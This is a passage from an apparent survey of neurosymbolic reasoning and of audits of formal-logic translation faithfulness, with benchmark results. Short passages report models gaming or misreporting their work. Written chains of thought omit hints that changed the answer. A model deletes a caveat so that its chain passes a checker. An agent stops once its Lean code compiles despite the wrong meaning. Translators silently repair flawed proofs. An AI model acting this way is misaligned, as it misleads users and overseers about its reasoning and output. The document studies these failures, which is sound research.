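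*LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) has a model translate premises and conclusion into first-order logic for the theorem prover Prover9. According to *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems* (2025), researchers usually give the model eight worked examples, have it translate each problem ten times, and take the majority verdict. Repetition helps because Prover9 rejects any formula it cannot parse. On ProofWriter, a collection of small sets of facts and rules in very simple English, GPT-4 scored 26 points higher with LINC than with a chain of thought. On FOLIO, which experts wrote in more natural English, the two methods did about equally well but failed differently. Chains of thought contained invalid steps or missed the proof, while translations left out unstated assumptions, such as that a named character is a person. *IFDNS* (2026) still lists loss of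 information in translation as a common weakness of such systems.

### Whether the gain lasted

Newer models solve many of these puzzles unaided. In *Prove What You Can*, Canoğlu and Qara (2026) reran the older methods with five recent models, mostly cheaper versions such as GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They added ProverQA, whose hard problems need six to nine steps of reasoning, and PrOntoQA, the puzzles about made-up creatures. The table gives the average percentage of right answers.

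| Method | FOLIO | ProverQA | ProofWriter | PrOntoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 80.0 | 65.4 | 83.2 | 95.2 |
| Chain of thought | 80.9 | 65.0 | 87.0 | 99.5 |
| Whole problem translated once | 77.5 | 71.5 | 97.2 | 100.0 |
| Logic-LM | 83.1 | 73.9 | 81.6 | 97.8 |
| LINC | 78.0 | 64.8 | 96.4 | 100.0 |
| Canoğlu and Qara's hybrid | 88.4 | 78.8 | 96.8 | 100.0 |

Translating the whole problem still helps on ProofWriter, where a sentence such as "If something is big then it visits the rabbit" is already structured like a formula. The gain depends on how well the model does alone. Translation raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score from 72.9 per cent with a chain of thought to 94.7, but GPT-5 Nano's only from 96.0 to 99.1. On FOLIO, four of the five models did worse with translation than when they answered directly.

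The hybrid uses logic more sparingly. A model writes a proof in English as a list of small steps and cites the premises or earlier steps that each one relies on. The system translates each step into logic separately, and Prover9 tests whether the cited premises and steps entail it. If the model's verdict is "true" or "false", the system keeps it. If the verdict is "uncertain", Prover9 tries to prove the claim, and then its negation, from the premises and the steps that passed.

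This works because the models rarely gave the opposite of the right answer. They usually erred by stopping too soon and answering "uncertain", as they did on 47.4 per cent of the ProverQA problems that had a definite answer. The prover changed 378 "uncertain" answers, 326 of them correctly. Of the 52 wrong changes, 41 came from contradictory translations, from which the prover could derive anything. Testing for contradictory premises before each proof, as recommended for the refund policy, should catch most of these.

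*When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (He and Wang, 2025) examines which problems benefit from a solver, using GPT-4o, a model that does not reason at length before it answers. Solvers helped most on Zebra puzzles, which give clues about a row of houses and ask for each house's colour, owner, pet and so on. With six houses and six features there are 720⁶ possible arrangements, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁷, and a solver can search them systematically and backtrack from dead ends. GPT-4o solved 28.2 per cent of the puzzles by chain of thought and 71.7 per cent by writing constraints for a solver, after seeing one example that translated a puzzle sentence by sentence. On a collection of inferences from everyday facts, however, its accuracy fell from 81.8 to 27.4 per cent when it had to write them as logic, because its translations left out rules that a reader would take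 for granted.

Models trained to reason at length now do much of the search themselves. *ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 each solved roughly four in five of the Zebra puzzles without a solver, more than GPT-4o had solved with one. Both still failed on most of the largest puzzles, which require the longest search.

Reasoning models may also be better at writing logic. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Excel in Complex Logical Reasoning with Formal Language?*, had models answer 66 kinds of task in English, in Python, as formulas for the Z3 solver, and as constraints. Most did best in English, and the gap widened on hard tasks. The exception was QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that did well in all four formats. Small reasoning models did not have this advantage, and one with 7 billion parameters was worse at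 writing constraints than similar models without reasoning training.

A solver helps little if the model cannot translate the problem into logic. *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition* (2025) reports 92.1 per cent accuracy for a solver system with GPT-4o and 8.0 per cent with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. How well small models do also depends on the task and the instructions, though. Given one worked example, the smallest model He and Wang tested, with 13 billion parameters, solved 20.0 per cent of the hard Zebra puzzles with a solver, while GPT-4o solved 8.9 per cent without one.

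None of these comparisons tests a solver against the strongest current models at full reasoning effort. The trend suggests that a solver would improve accuracy only slightly on ordinary puzzles and more where the search is very long. Canoğlu and Qara also note that translating the whole problem suits users who need a certificate for each answer, even where another method is right more often.

### Right answers from wrong formulas

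In most of these experiments, a right final answer counts as a success even if the formulas behind it are wrong. For example, if the translator of the refund policy writes 35 days instead of 30 in both rules, the customer at day 40 still gets the right answer.

Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, call a translation verdict-preserving but unfaithful if it gets the same overall verdict as a reference translation, "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable", but is not logically equivalent to it. To test equivalence, a solver checks whether any assignment makes the translation true and the reference false, and then whether any does the reverse. If neither exists, the two are equivalent. Reversing a "greater than" sign is often enough to produce an unfaithful translation with the same verdict.

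Their main benchmark contains 950 model-written translations that ran without errors. Of these, 260 (27 per cent) gave the expected verdict but were not equivalent to the reference. Some may be defensible readings of the text, since a reference is only one person's or program's choice. But checking only the verdict cannot distinguish these 260 from the other 690, because the verdicts are the same.

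A wrong translation is less likely to give the right answer by luck on a Zebra puzzle than on a question with three possible answers. The puzzle asks for the whole arrangement of houses, so a mistranslated clue will often produce a visibly wrong grid or no solution. The error can still go unnoticed if the other clues are enough to determine the right answer.

### Checking a written chain step by step

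A checker that examines each step can find errors that a right final answer hides. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VERICOT*, built such a checker, VeriCoT, for reasoning about documents as well as puzzles. A language model translates each step into a formula F, and Z3 compares F with K, the set of statements established so far. There are three possible results:

- If F contradicts K, the system reports a contradiction.
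- If K entails F, the system adds F to K.
- If neither holds, the step is consistent with K but does not follow from it. The model then looks for missing premises in the question, in the source document or in common knowledge.

The system translates the proposed premises and discards any that contradict K. If K and the remaining premises entail F, it adds those premises and F to K. Otherwise it marks the step *ungrounded*. It marks a step *untranslatable* if the model cannot translate it into the supported logic after several attempts. A chain passes only if every step does. A language model can then judge the premises, because Z3 does not check whether a premise such as "the sky is purple" is true.

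In Feng and colleagues' example, the question is whether Charlie qualifies for a benefit in 2023. The first step in the chain of thought is that he was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. K is empty, so nothing entails this step, and the system takes it from the question as a premise. The second step, that Charlie is at most 18, requires the common-knowledge premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth. The third step, that any child of 18 or younger who lives with a parent qualifies, follows from a broader rule in the source document for children under 21. The conclusion that Charlie qualifies then follows from K without further premises.

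Feng and colleagues write that the system would report a contradiction if the second step had wrongly given Charlie's age as "at most 15", but their formulas do not support this. The premise only limits his age to 18, and a ten-year-old satisfies both limits, so Z3 would find the step consistent with K but not entailed by it. A contradiction would require another premise that sets a minimum age. The wrong step would still lead to the right conclusion, because a child of at most 15 is also under 21, so a test of the final answer alone would miss the error.

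The VeriCoT paper reports tests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, on 400 ProofWriter puzzles, 340 biomedical questions from BioASQ and 367 questions about American tax law from SARA. Its "precision" is the share of passing chains whose final answer is right, which does not measure how many of those chains reason validly. The column for chains that failed is derived from the paper's other figures.

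| Questions | Chains that passed | Right answers among these | Right answers among the rest | Right answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 94.1% | 61% | 75.8% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 84.3% | 80% | 81.4% |
| SARA | 15.2% | 87.0% | 79% | 80.0% |

On ProofWriter, passing is a strong sign that the answer is correct. On the other two collections, the evidence is much weaker than the paper's description of a "strong predictor" suggests. Only about 86 biomedical chains and 56 tax chains passed, so the gaps of four and eight points could be due to chance. Most chains that failed also had correct answers, so a user who accepted only passing chains would reject most of the correct answers on tax law.

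Canoğlu and Qara found a similar signal when they compared proofs in which every step passed with proofs in which only some did. On FOLIO, the model's own verdict was right for 87.4 per cent of problems in the first group and 78.5 per cent in the second. On ProverQA, the figures were 65.3 and 57.1 per cent. A chain of valid steps can still stop before it reaches the answer. On ProverQA, the chains that ended in a mistaken "uncertain" were mostly valid but about half as long as the successful ones.

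Feng and colleagues gave the model VeriCoT's error reports and asked it to revise its reasoning. In runs without the premise judge, this raised the share of chains that passed from 45.2 to 60.1 per cent on ProofWriter and from 15.2 to 25.2 per cent on tax law. Final accuracy changed by less than two points, falling from 75.8 to 74.1 per cent on ProofWriter and rising by 0.6 points on BioASQ and 1.4 on tax law.

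One of their examples shows how a revision can raise the pass rate without improving the answer. A chain about tax law contained the remark that "there might be jurisdictional implications", which the system could not translate because the remark expresses a possibility. The model deleted it, and the chain passed. The remark was not needed for the answer in this case, but a model that learns to pass such a checker may learn to leave out caveats that a reader would want.

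Feng and colleagues also used the checker to select training data for a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, which they trained on chains that Claude had written. The model scored 47.3 per cent on ProofWriter after training on randomly chosen chains, about the same as before training, and 51.1 per cent after training on chains that had passed the checker. They attribute the gain to the higher share of right answers among passing chains.

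### What a supplied premise can hide

Almost all the chains that passed needed premises supplied by the checker. When Feng and colleagues switched off premise generation, the share that passed dropped to 3.3 per cent on ProofWriter, 2.9 per cent on BioASQ and 0.6 per cent on tax law. People also leave premises unstated when they argue, so a checker that added none would reject nearly every argument.

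However, any step that does not contradict K will pass the entailment test if the right premise is added. Both "if K, then F" and F itself always work. In the Charlie example, the first premise was identical to the first step, which was harmless because the question contained the same facts. The entailment test can't distinguish this case from one where the model invents a fact to justify a mistake.

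Suppose the shop's chatbot reasons that the kettle arrived 25 days ago, that this is within 30 days, and that the customer can therefore get a refund. The last step becomes valid if the system adds the premise that anyone who returns an item within 30 days of delivery gets a refund. This contradicts the shop's second rule, because the customer bought the kettle 40 days ago. But the contradiction appears only if that rule and the purchase date are already in K. VeriCoT adds premises to support the steps of the chain, so a rule that the chain doesn't use may never enter K.

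In one of Feng and colleagues' ProofWriter examples, a chain of thought claimed that the mouse eats the tiger and that there are no other eating relationships. The claim is false, since the puzzle also says that the rabbit eats the dog. The system rejected the step as ungrounded rather than as a contradiction, because the fact about the rabbit was not among the premises it had collected.

The premises VeriCoT supplies can also expose errors. One question was about delivering drugs through channels in cell membranes. According to the source, only molecules of up to 1,000 daltons (a unit of molecular mass) can pass through these channels, but the chain of thought concluded that large therapeutic molecules could. VeriCoT supplied the premise that such molecules weigh more than 1,000 daltons, and Z3 then found a contradiction.

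The judge that screens premises for invented facts is another language model. On tax law, it rated 93.5 per cent of the premises from documents as well grounded and 83.9 per cent of those from common knowledge as acceptable. At the latter rate, three independent common-knowledge premises would all be acceptable only 59 per cent of the time. These percentages are based on the judge's own ratings, so they do not measure how often the judge is wrong.

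Feng and colleagues acknowledge that VeriCoT cannot guarantee that the premises or the original English reasoning are correct. But they say it lists the premises in English, so a reader can decide whether to accept the hidden assumptions without having to find them first. This saves work when the list is short and the reader knows the subject. In the kettle case, a shop employee would probably spot "within 30 days of delivery" at once, but a customer might not.

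### Checking a mathematical proof piece by piece

Mathematical proofs depend less on unstated common knowledge, and Lean can check long ones. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean to find the first wrong step in a proof written in English, or to confirm that there is none. Giving Lean the whole theorem would not do this, because if a proof goes from a to b and then to c, an automatic prover might find its own route from a to c and never examine a faulty step through b.

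Their system, FaithSieve, therefore has a language model split the proof into small moves, about 16 on average. The model records what the proof has established and what remains to be shown before and after each move. It then scans for suspicious moves, selects about a third for closer inspection, and writes out the *obligations* of each, the statements that must be true for the move to be legitimate. For example, if the proof splits into cases, the obligation may be that the cases cover every possibility.

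One proof in the collection claimed that X² + 7 is the sum of the squares of four polynomials, X² + 2 and three copies of −1. At X = 1, the left side is 8 and the right side is 9 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 12. The system wrote the negation of the claim in Lean and proved it, showing that the step was wrong.

Before the system tries to prove a Lean statement, it screens the statement for faithfulness. A model lists the premises and conclusions of the English obligation and scores how well the Lean version preserves each, from 0 to 1. The overall score is

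S = √(P × C) × H,

where P is the average score for the premises, C the average for the conclusions and H a general score for matters such as the direction of an implication. If a statement drops one of three premises and is otherwise perfect except for an H of 0.9, its score is √(2/3 × 1) × 0.9, or about 0.73. A statement that scores too low goes back for revision, together with a report of what changed. If it never passes, the system records the result as inconclusive. A high average cannot make up for a serious fault, such as proving the converse of the claim.

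Wang and colleagues tested FaithSieve on proofs that GPT-4o had written and mathematics PhD students had marked. On 350 olympiad proofs, GPT-5.4 correctly located the first error, or reported that there was none, in 72.3 per cent of cases when it judged them directly and 81.4 per cent as part of FaithSieve. On 200 university-level proofs, the figures were 75.0 and 84.5 per cent. When the team removed the formal evidence but kept the small moves, accuracy on the olympiad proofs fell to 73.4 per cent. When they kept the evidence but loosened the screening, Lean proofs of the wrong statements reduced accuracy to 70.9 per cent, lower than with no Lean proofs and lower than direct judging.

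FaithSieve used 137 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) as a single direct judgement, but extra computation alone did not explain the gain. On the university proofs, a vote among five direct judgements reached 76.0 per cent, as did two critics with an adjudicator. In a separate test with a smaller model, a vote among 241 judgements used about as many tokens as FaithSieve but got 51.0 per cent of the problems right, while FaithSieve got 61.0 per cent. All 241 judgements were identical on 90 of the 200 problems in that test, so voting could not correct any errors there.

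FaithSieve did better than direct judging because it raised fewer false alarms about correct proofs (14 instead of 33 on the olympiad set and 9 instead of 22 on the university set) and located errors more precisely. It did not reduce false approvals. Of the 197 olympiad proofs that contained an error, each method approved 8. Of the 70 faulty university proofs, direct judging approved 4 and FaithSieve 6. FaithSieve is therefore more helpful to a mathematician who wants to repair a proof than to someone whose main worry is accepting a bad one.

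The screening is also fairly weak. Two experts compared 135 Lean statements with the English obligations behind them and judged 20 unfaithful. FaithSieve had accepted 13 of these 20, including some that were trivially true or had extra assumptions. Of all the statements it accepted, 89 per cent were faithful, only slightly more than the 85 per cent among all 135. This small improvement is hard to reconcile with the large loss of accuracy when the team loosened the screening. However, the sample contains only 20 unfaithful statements, and the screen may catch the ones that do the most damage. Wang and colleagues say that the screen does not guarantee faithfulness, and recommend keeping every formal result traceable to the English claim behind it.

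### Whether the written chain produced the answer

A model may not have reached its answer by the steps in its written chain of thought, even if those steps are valid and their translation into logic is faithful. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested this by adding hints about the answer to questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. A chain that leaves out the hint could still consist entirely of valid steps and pass a checker such as VeriCoT.

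Canoğlu and Qara therefore do not assume that the steps their prover accepts explain the model's internal reasoning. A sound proof from true premises supports its conclusion however the model reached it, so a customer can rely on the proof to learn whether the policy allows her refund. But the proof may have played no part in producing the chatbot's answer, so an engineer can't rely on it to predict what the chatbot will tell the next customer.

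When a solver derives the answer from formulas, as in Logic-LM, changing the formulas changes the answer in a predictable way. But the model still writes the formulas. If it translates "within 30 days" as "within 30 days of delivery", the formulas show this interpretation but not why the model produced it.

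## Audits of whether formal translations mean what the text says

A proof assistant accepts any statement that obeys its rules, whether or not anyone meant to make it. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, illustrate this with the extreme value theorem from university calculus: "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." On the number line, a compact set is one that is bounded and includes its edges, such as the numbers from 0 to 1 with 0 and 1 themselves. With K for the set and f for the function, their three Lean versions amount to this:

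- **A.** If K is compact and not empty and f is continuous on K, then there is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K.
- **B.** If K is compact and f is continuous on K, then there is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in K.
- **C.** If K is compact and not empty and f is continuous on K, then for every y in K there is an x in K such that f(y) ≤ f(x).

Lean accepts all three as well formed, but only A is faithful. B is false because the empty set is compact and contains no x. C is trivially true, since one can always choose x = y. It is like saying that everybody knows of someone at least as tall as themselves, whereas A is like saying that one person is at least as tall as everybody. An automatic prover would prove C at once, so a system that keeps every translation with a proof would keep C.

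The English sentence omits the condition that K must not be empty, because mathematicians take it for granted. A word-for-word translation therefore produces the false version B, while the faithful version includes the missing condition.

### Six kinds of loss

Mistranslations fall into about six overlapping kinds. Version C, for example, has its quantifiers ("there is" and "for every") in the wrong order and also has almost no content.

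| Loss | In a refund policy | In mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped condition | The policy covers unused items, the formula covers all items | Version B |
| Added restriction | The formula covers online purchases only | A theorem about real and complex vector spaces, stated for complex ones only |
| Reversed quantifier or implication | "If she gets a refund, she returned it within 30 days" | Version C |
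| Wrong object or domain | Days since delivery instead of purchase | Monoids instead of groups |
| Vacuity | A rule for returns that are both early and late | A condition on loops that every function meets |
| Ambiguity settled silently | Whether day 30 counts as "within 30 days" | Which numbers a vector space uses, when the text doesn't specify |

Specialists can mistake a wrong mathematical object in a translation for a difference in style. Mohammad and Sheikh describe a translation of the theorem that a structure-preserving map between groups is one-to-one if it sends only the neutral element to the neutral element. The translation replaced groups with monoids, whose elements, unlike those of groups, need not have inverses. The theorem fails for monoids. For example, adding the two numbers in a pair of natural numbers sends only (0, 0) to 0, but it sends both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to 1. Mohammad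 and Sheikh nevertheless treat the change as a matter of convention that doesn't affect what follows from the statement.

Dropping an assumption makes a theorem stronger and often false, so a prover may fail to prove it. A test that rejects unprovable statements is therefore more likely to catch a dropped assumption than an added one, which makes the theorem weaker and usually easier to prove. Mohammad and Sheikh applied fixed edits to correct Lean statements to introduce known kinds of error, then measured how many this test caught. At a setting where it wrongly rejected 3 per cent of the faithful statements, the test caught 62 per cent of dropped assumptions, 46 per cent of quantifier errors and 18 per cent of errors in the types of objects.

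### How many well-formed translations are wrong

In a pilot study, Mohammad and Sheikh found that 19 per cent of one system's translations of graduate-level analysis changed the meaning. They describe the system only as state of the art and give few details of the labelling, so the figure is a rough guide.

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) documents its audit much more fully. Eight systems translated 227 statements from four university textbooks. A translation passed if it compiled in Lean, meaning it had no syntax or type errors, and if GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness.

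As a check on these judges, three blinded reviewers rated translations that another system, Harmonic's Aristotle, had produced for 60 randomly chosen statements. One translation was missing, and the automatic test agreed with the majority of reviewers on 54 of the other 59 (91.5 per cent). With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 82 to 96 per cent. The reviewers confirmed 44 of the 46 translations that had passed the test. The judges were less reliable when they rejected a translation. Of the seven that compiled but failed on meaning, the reviewers considered only four unfaithful.

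Zhang and colleagues also built an agent around GPT-5.2. It could get a draft from a specialised model, look up names in Lean's mathematical library, and compile its attempts and read the error messages. Its translations compiled for 87.2 per cent of the statements but passed the whole test for only 57.7 per cent. Human reviewers examined all 67 translations that compiled but failed the test, and confirmed errors in 54. So for at least 23.8 per cent of the statements, the agent's final translation was valid Lean but had the wrong meaning.

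One subtle error was in the translation of a theorem about complex functions. The theorem required the function to map every loop in its domain to a loop that can shrink to a point without crossing zero. The Lean version required only that such a shrinkable loop exist for every loop in the domain, without requiring the function to map one to the other. A loop that stays at one point always qualifies, so every function meets the condition.

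The other error came from a convention in Lean's library, which defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. The textbook states that a non-empty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if all products and inverses of its members are also in the set. The author assumes, without saying so, that the matrices are invertible. Without that assumption, the set containing only the zero matrix meets both conditions in Lean but does not contain the identity. The three reviewers gave this translation 10, 5 and 2 points, so even careful reviewers can disagree about whether a translation is missing an unstated assumption.

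### What compiler feedback improves

Zhang and colleagues ran the agent with every combination of its three tools. Access to Lean's error messages raised the share of statements that compiled by an average of 49.3 percentage points. Statements that also passed the test of meaning accounted for 27.2 points of this gain, and statements that failed it accounted for 22.1 points, nearly half. When the agent had no other tools, the error messages raised the number of translations that compiled from 54 to 203. The number that also passed the test rose from 45 to 127, and the number that compiled but had the wrong meaning, according to the judges, rose from 9 to 76.

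The agent was instructed to check the meaning, but its run ended as soon as Lean accepted a version, so nothing forced it to recheck. Longer runs passed less often. When the agent had error messages, 82.9 per cent of its runs of one or two steps passed, compared with 11.5 per cent of runs of 19 to 24 steps. Hard statements need more steps, which probably explains part of the fall, but without error messages the pass rate fell much less, from 34.5 to 18.9 per cent. Systems such as Logic-LM, which return a solver's error messages to the model, may run the same risk, because a model can often remove an error by deleting or changing the part of the formula that caused it.

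When the agent could search the library as well as see error messages, the share of statements that compiled but had the wrong meaning fell by 8.1 percentage points. The number of faithful translations did not clearly increase.

### Research-level statements

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SHADOWBENCH*, compare translations with a reference, the intended formal theorem T. They avoid comparing the wording. Instead, they prepare a set of smaller theorems, called *shadows*, that follow from T and together imply it. A generated statement T̂ passes if it compiles and Lean can prove that

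T̂ ⇒ Sᵢ for every shadow Sᵢ, and S₁ ∧ ... ∧ Sₙ ⇒ T̂,

where ∧ stands for "and". Since the shadows together are equivalent to T, a statement that passes is equivalent to T as well.

Suppose T is "a customer who returns an item within 30 days gets a refund and free postage". Its shadows are "... gets a refund" and "... gets free postage". A translation that includes only the refund fails because it doesn't imply the shadow about postage. A translation that adds a voucher to the refund and free postage implies both shadows, but it also fails because the shadows don't imply the voucher.

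The collection contains 178 problems from postgraduate textbooks and research, and systems had to write both the statement and its proof. The best system combined Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, with a set of search and compilation tools called Numina-Lean-Agent. Its output compiled for 61.8 per cent of the problems, but its statement was equivalent to the intended one for 11.2 per cent.

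Of its 110 compiling outputs, 20 were equivalent to the intended theorem, 20 were weaker (they provably followed from it but did not imply all of it), and 5 were stronger (they implied all of it but did not provably follow from it). Lean could not complete the proof in either direction for the other 65. The requirement to supply a proof may favour errors towards weaker statements, since these are easier to prove.

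Two mathematicians judged the outputs that compiled from six other configurations. The published rates imply that they found 43 of the 242 faithful, and that 40 of these, and no others, passed the shadow test. This is strong evidence for the test, though the sample did not include the best system. By majority, three model judges with three votes each approved 17 of the same outputs, but only 4 of those were faithful. The judges in Zhang and colleagues' audit did far better on textbook statements, so success on one collection does not reliably predict success on another.

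On ProofNet, an older collection of undergraduate exercises, the share of statements that compiled exceeded the share that passed the shadow test by an average of only 2.1 percentage points across 16 models. Most of these exercises have a single conclusion and need no supporting definitions, so a translation has less to leave out. The table gives results from both audits, but they tested meaning differently, so the figures can be compared only within one collection.

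| Collection | System | Compiled | Passed the test of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook statements | GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8% | 19.8% |
| Textbook statements | GPT-5.2 agent with tools | 87.2% | 57.7% |
| Textbook statements | GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94.3% | 83.3% |
| Textbook statements | Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96.0% | 83.3% |
| ShadowBench | Claude Code (Opus 4.8) with Numina | 61.8% | 11.2% |
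| ProofNet | Claude Opus 4.6 | 96.5% | 90.6% |

### A correct proof of a weaker theorem

Weaker statements also appear in published work. OpenAI has released a collection of mathematical results with Lean projects for 173 manuscripts. In *MechAlign*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to compare 201 main theorems from these projects with informal descriptions of them. They give no error rate because people have not yet settled the cases the model flagged, but they work through one case in detail.

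The manuscript claims that there is a two-dimensional space, made of finitely many points, edges and triangles, whose loops form a group with an unusual combination of geometric properties. The Lean theorem includes the group's properties but doesn't require the space to be two-dimensional, so a space with higher-dimensional pieces would also satisfy it. The Lean proof is correct, but it proves less than the manuscript claims. In version B of the extreme value theorem, dropping an assumption made the statement stronger, but here the missing condition is part of the conclusion, so dropping it makes the statement weaker.

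OpenAI's notes on the project say that the Lean version leaves out the dimension. The theorem that Lean verified does not show this omission, because it consists of the name "MainStatement". To find out what that name stands for, a reader has to follow definitions through 24 of the 4,550 declarations in the files that the theorem draws on. When Shen and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra access to the whole project and asked for a review, it concentrated on details of the proof, missed the omission and reported that the theorem matched the claim. A reviewer of a translated refund policy faces a small version of this task whenever a rule uses a word such as "eligible" that is defined elsewhere.

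### When the judge is wrong more often than the translator

As translators improve, a larger share of a judge's rejections will be mistakes. Zhang and colleagues express this with three quantities. Let e be the share of compiling translations that are unfaithful, m the share of unfaithful ones that the judge accepts, and f the share of faithful ones that it rejects. The judge then rightly rejects a share e(1 − m) of all compiling translations and wrongly rejects a share (1 − e)f, so the proportion of its rejections that are right is

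e(1 − m) / [e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f].

When m and f are both 10 per cent, 79 per cent of the rejections are right if 30 per cent of the translations are unfaithful, but only 8 per cent of the rejections are right if 1 per cent of the translations are unfaithful.

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 seem to have reached this point on textbook statements. GPT-5.2, the only judge at that stage, accepted their translations for 83.3 per cent of the statements and rejected 54 that compiled. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 review the 54 rejections with access to Lean, and then had GPT-6.1 Sol review them. The two models classed only 4 as translation errors. They attributed 32 to the judge, 11 to textbook statements that were false, ambiguous or incomplete as given, and 7 to a mixture of both.

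The review's findings call for caution because Claude Opus 5.5 was reviewing some of its own work, and the same procedure had found only 47 of 57 errors in cases that people had already labelled. Nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, and the textbooks are public, so the models may have seen them in training. But some of the evidence against GPT-5.2 as a judge doesn't depend on any reviewer, because Lean proved the two models' translations of a statement equivalent in nine cases where GPT-5.2 graded them differently.

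Human reviewers also disagree and make mistakes. In the sample from Aristotle, pairs of reviewers agreed on 76 to 91 per cent of cases. Across the audits, checks in Lean showed that the majority of reviewers had accepted at least three unfaithful translations. One of these omitted the condition a ≤ b, which made the statement false.

### Texts that leave the translation open

Reference translations written by experts can also be wrong. Han and colleagues left out 31 per cent of ProofNet's problems because other researchers had already found faults in the references. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) discusses one such fault in the reference translation of an exercise from a linear algebra textbook. The translation covers only vector spaces over the complex numbers, but the textbook's author meant the exercise to cover the real numbers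 as well. Readers can't tell this from the exercise alone, but an earlier passage in the book explains that the letter F stands for either the real or the complex numbers.

To test whether models detect such gaps, Feng, Mao and colleagues prepared 146 pairs of an English statement and a Lean translation, and withheld the surrounding text. In 85 pairs, whether the translation was faithful depended on the withheld text. GPT-6 Astra, the best of eight models, identified this dependence 28.2 per cent of the time. It classified the translation as faithful in 25.5 per cent of cases and unfaithful in 46.3 per cent, although the statement and translation alone supported neither verdict.

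Astra had the mathematical ability to judge the translations. When the researchers supplied a context that made the translation right, and separately one that made it wrong, it judged both versions correctly 96.9 per cent of the time. When given no context, it usually added its own assumption without flagging it.

Even with the full context, a checker can correctly judge a translation faulty and still miss some of its errors. In a larger set of 460 pairs, four experts marked which phrases of the English and the Lean corresponded and where the two differed. Astra's overall verdicts had a balanced accuracy of 93.1 per cent, but it found every error in only 34.3 per cent of the faulty translations, and in only 4.5 per cent of those with two or more errors. Most of the errors it missed were in passages that it had not matched with anything in the other text. Someone who uses such a report to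 repair a translation will often fix one error and leave another.

### Translators that correct the original

When the purpose is to check an argument, a faithful translation has to preserve the argument's mistakes. Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, tested this by adding errors to proofs written in English. In a proof that goes from 2x + 3 = 17 to 2x = 14 and then to x = 7, for example, they might change 14 to 16 and see which number appeared in the Lean version. They also reversed symbols, such as ≤ to ≥, and deleted the justification of a step while keeping its result. In all, they made 2,637 such edits to proofs for competition and school problems and gave the edited proofs to seven models.

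The models mostly restored the original number or symbol. Five general or proof-writing models kept the changed version in only 6.3 per cent of the cases where the output clearly contained either version. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro restored the original number in 95.9 per cent of such cases on one of the two collections. Two systems built to translate proofs did better, but kept only 41.8 and 26.1 per cent of the changes. In one case, the English proof included a step rewriting 4 as 5², but the Lean proof used 2².

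All seven models followed a change more often when it was in the theorem's statement than in its proof. Gui and colleagues suggest that the models write whatever proof fits the statement and its context. The instructions may have contributed, since they asked for Lean code that compiles, and a proof with a false step does not compile. A language model assigned the labels, but mistakes should be rare for numbers and symbols, where labeling only requires checking which value appears.

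If the translator repairs a flawed proof while formalising it, the checker will approve an argument that the author never made, and so wrongly approve the original. The risk is greatest when a proof looks almost right, because the translator can then infer from the surrounding text what the author should have written. The problem probably extends beyond mathematics. For example, a model that formalises a chatbot's reasoning about a refund could replace a wrong date with the one that makes the conclusion follow.

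The wording of a problem also affects the results, even when the mathematics stays the same. ProofBridge, one of the two specialised systems, beat Gemini 3.1 Pro by 4.1 points in fully correct translations on the original text of one collection, but Gemini did better on all four paraphrases of the same problems.

### Plans and rules about time

There is less evidence about the languages engineers use for agents. The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) describes a planning problem by its objects, starting state and goal, and a program called a planner then searches for actions that reach the goal. Dantas and colleagues report that, on one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of translations from English into PDDL had the right meaning. The lower figure matches GPT-4o's result on Planetarium, a 2024 benchmark that tests whether a translation is equivalent to a reference. There, 96.1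 per cent of GPT-4o's translations were well formed and 94.4 per cent described a problem that a planner could solve, but only 24.8 per cent described the right problem.

Such errors are easy to make. Suppose the instruction is to put the red block on the blue one, and the translator writes the goal as blue on red. The file is well formed, the planner finds a plan, and a proof that the plan reaches the written goal would be correct, but the robot puts the blue block on the red one. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones probably do better. On textbook mathematics, GPT-5.2, acting as a judge, accepted 20.7 per cent of the statements it had translated itself and 83.3 per cent of those translated by GPT-6 Astra. The mathematical audits don't show whether translations of planning problems have improved similarly.

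One automatic test of a temporal logic formula is whether any trace satisfies it. A formula that fails forbids everything, so it is almost certainly a mistranslation. Passing is much weaker evidence that the translation is correct. For example, a translator might write the rule "the agent must not pay a refund until a manager approves it" as "not pay until approve". This formula passes because a trace in which the manager approves and the agent then pays satisfies it. But "until" in this logic requires that the approval eventually come. If the customer withdraws her request before the manager approves it and the agent closes the case without paying, the agent has obeyed the English rule but violated the formula.

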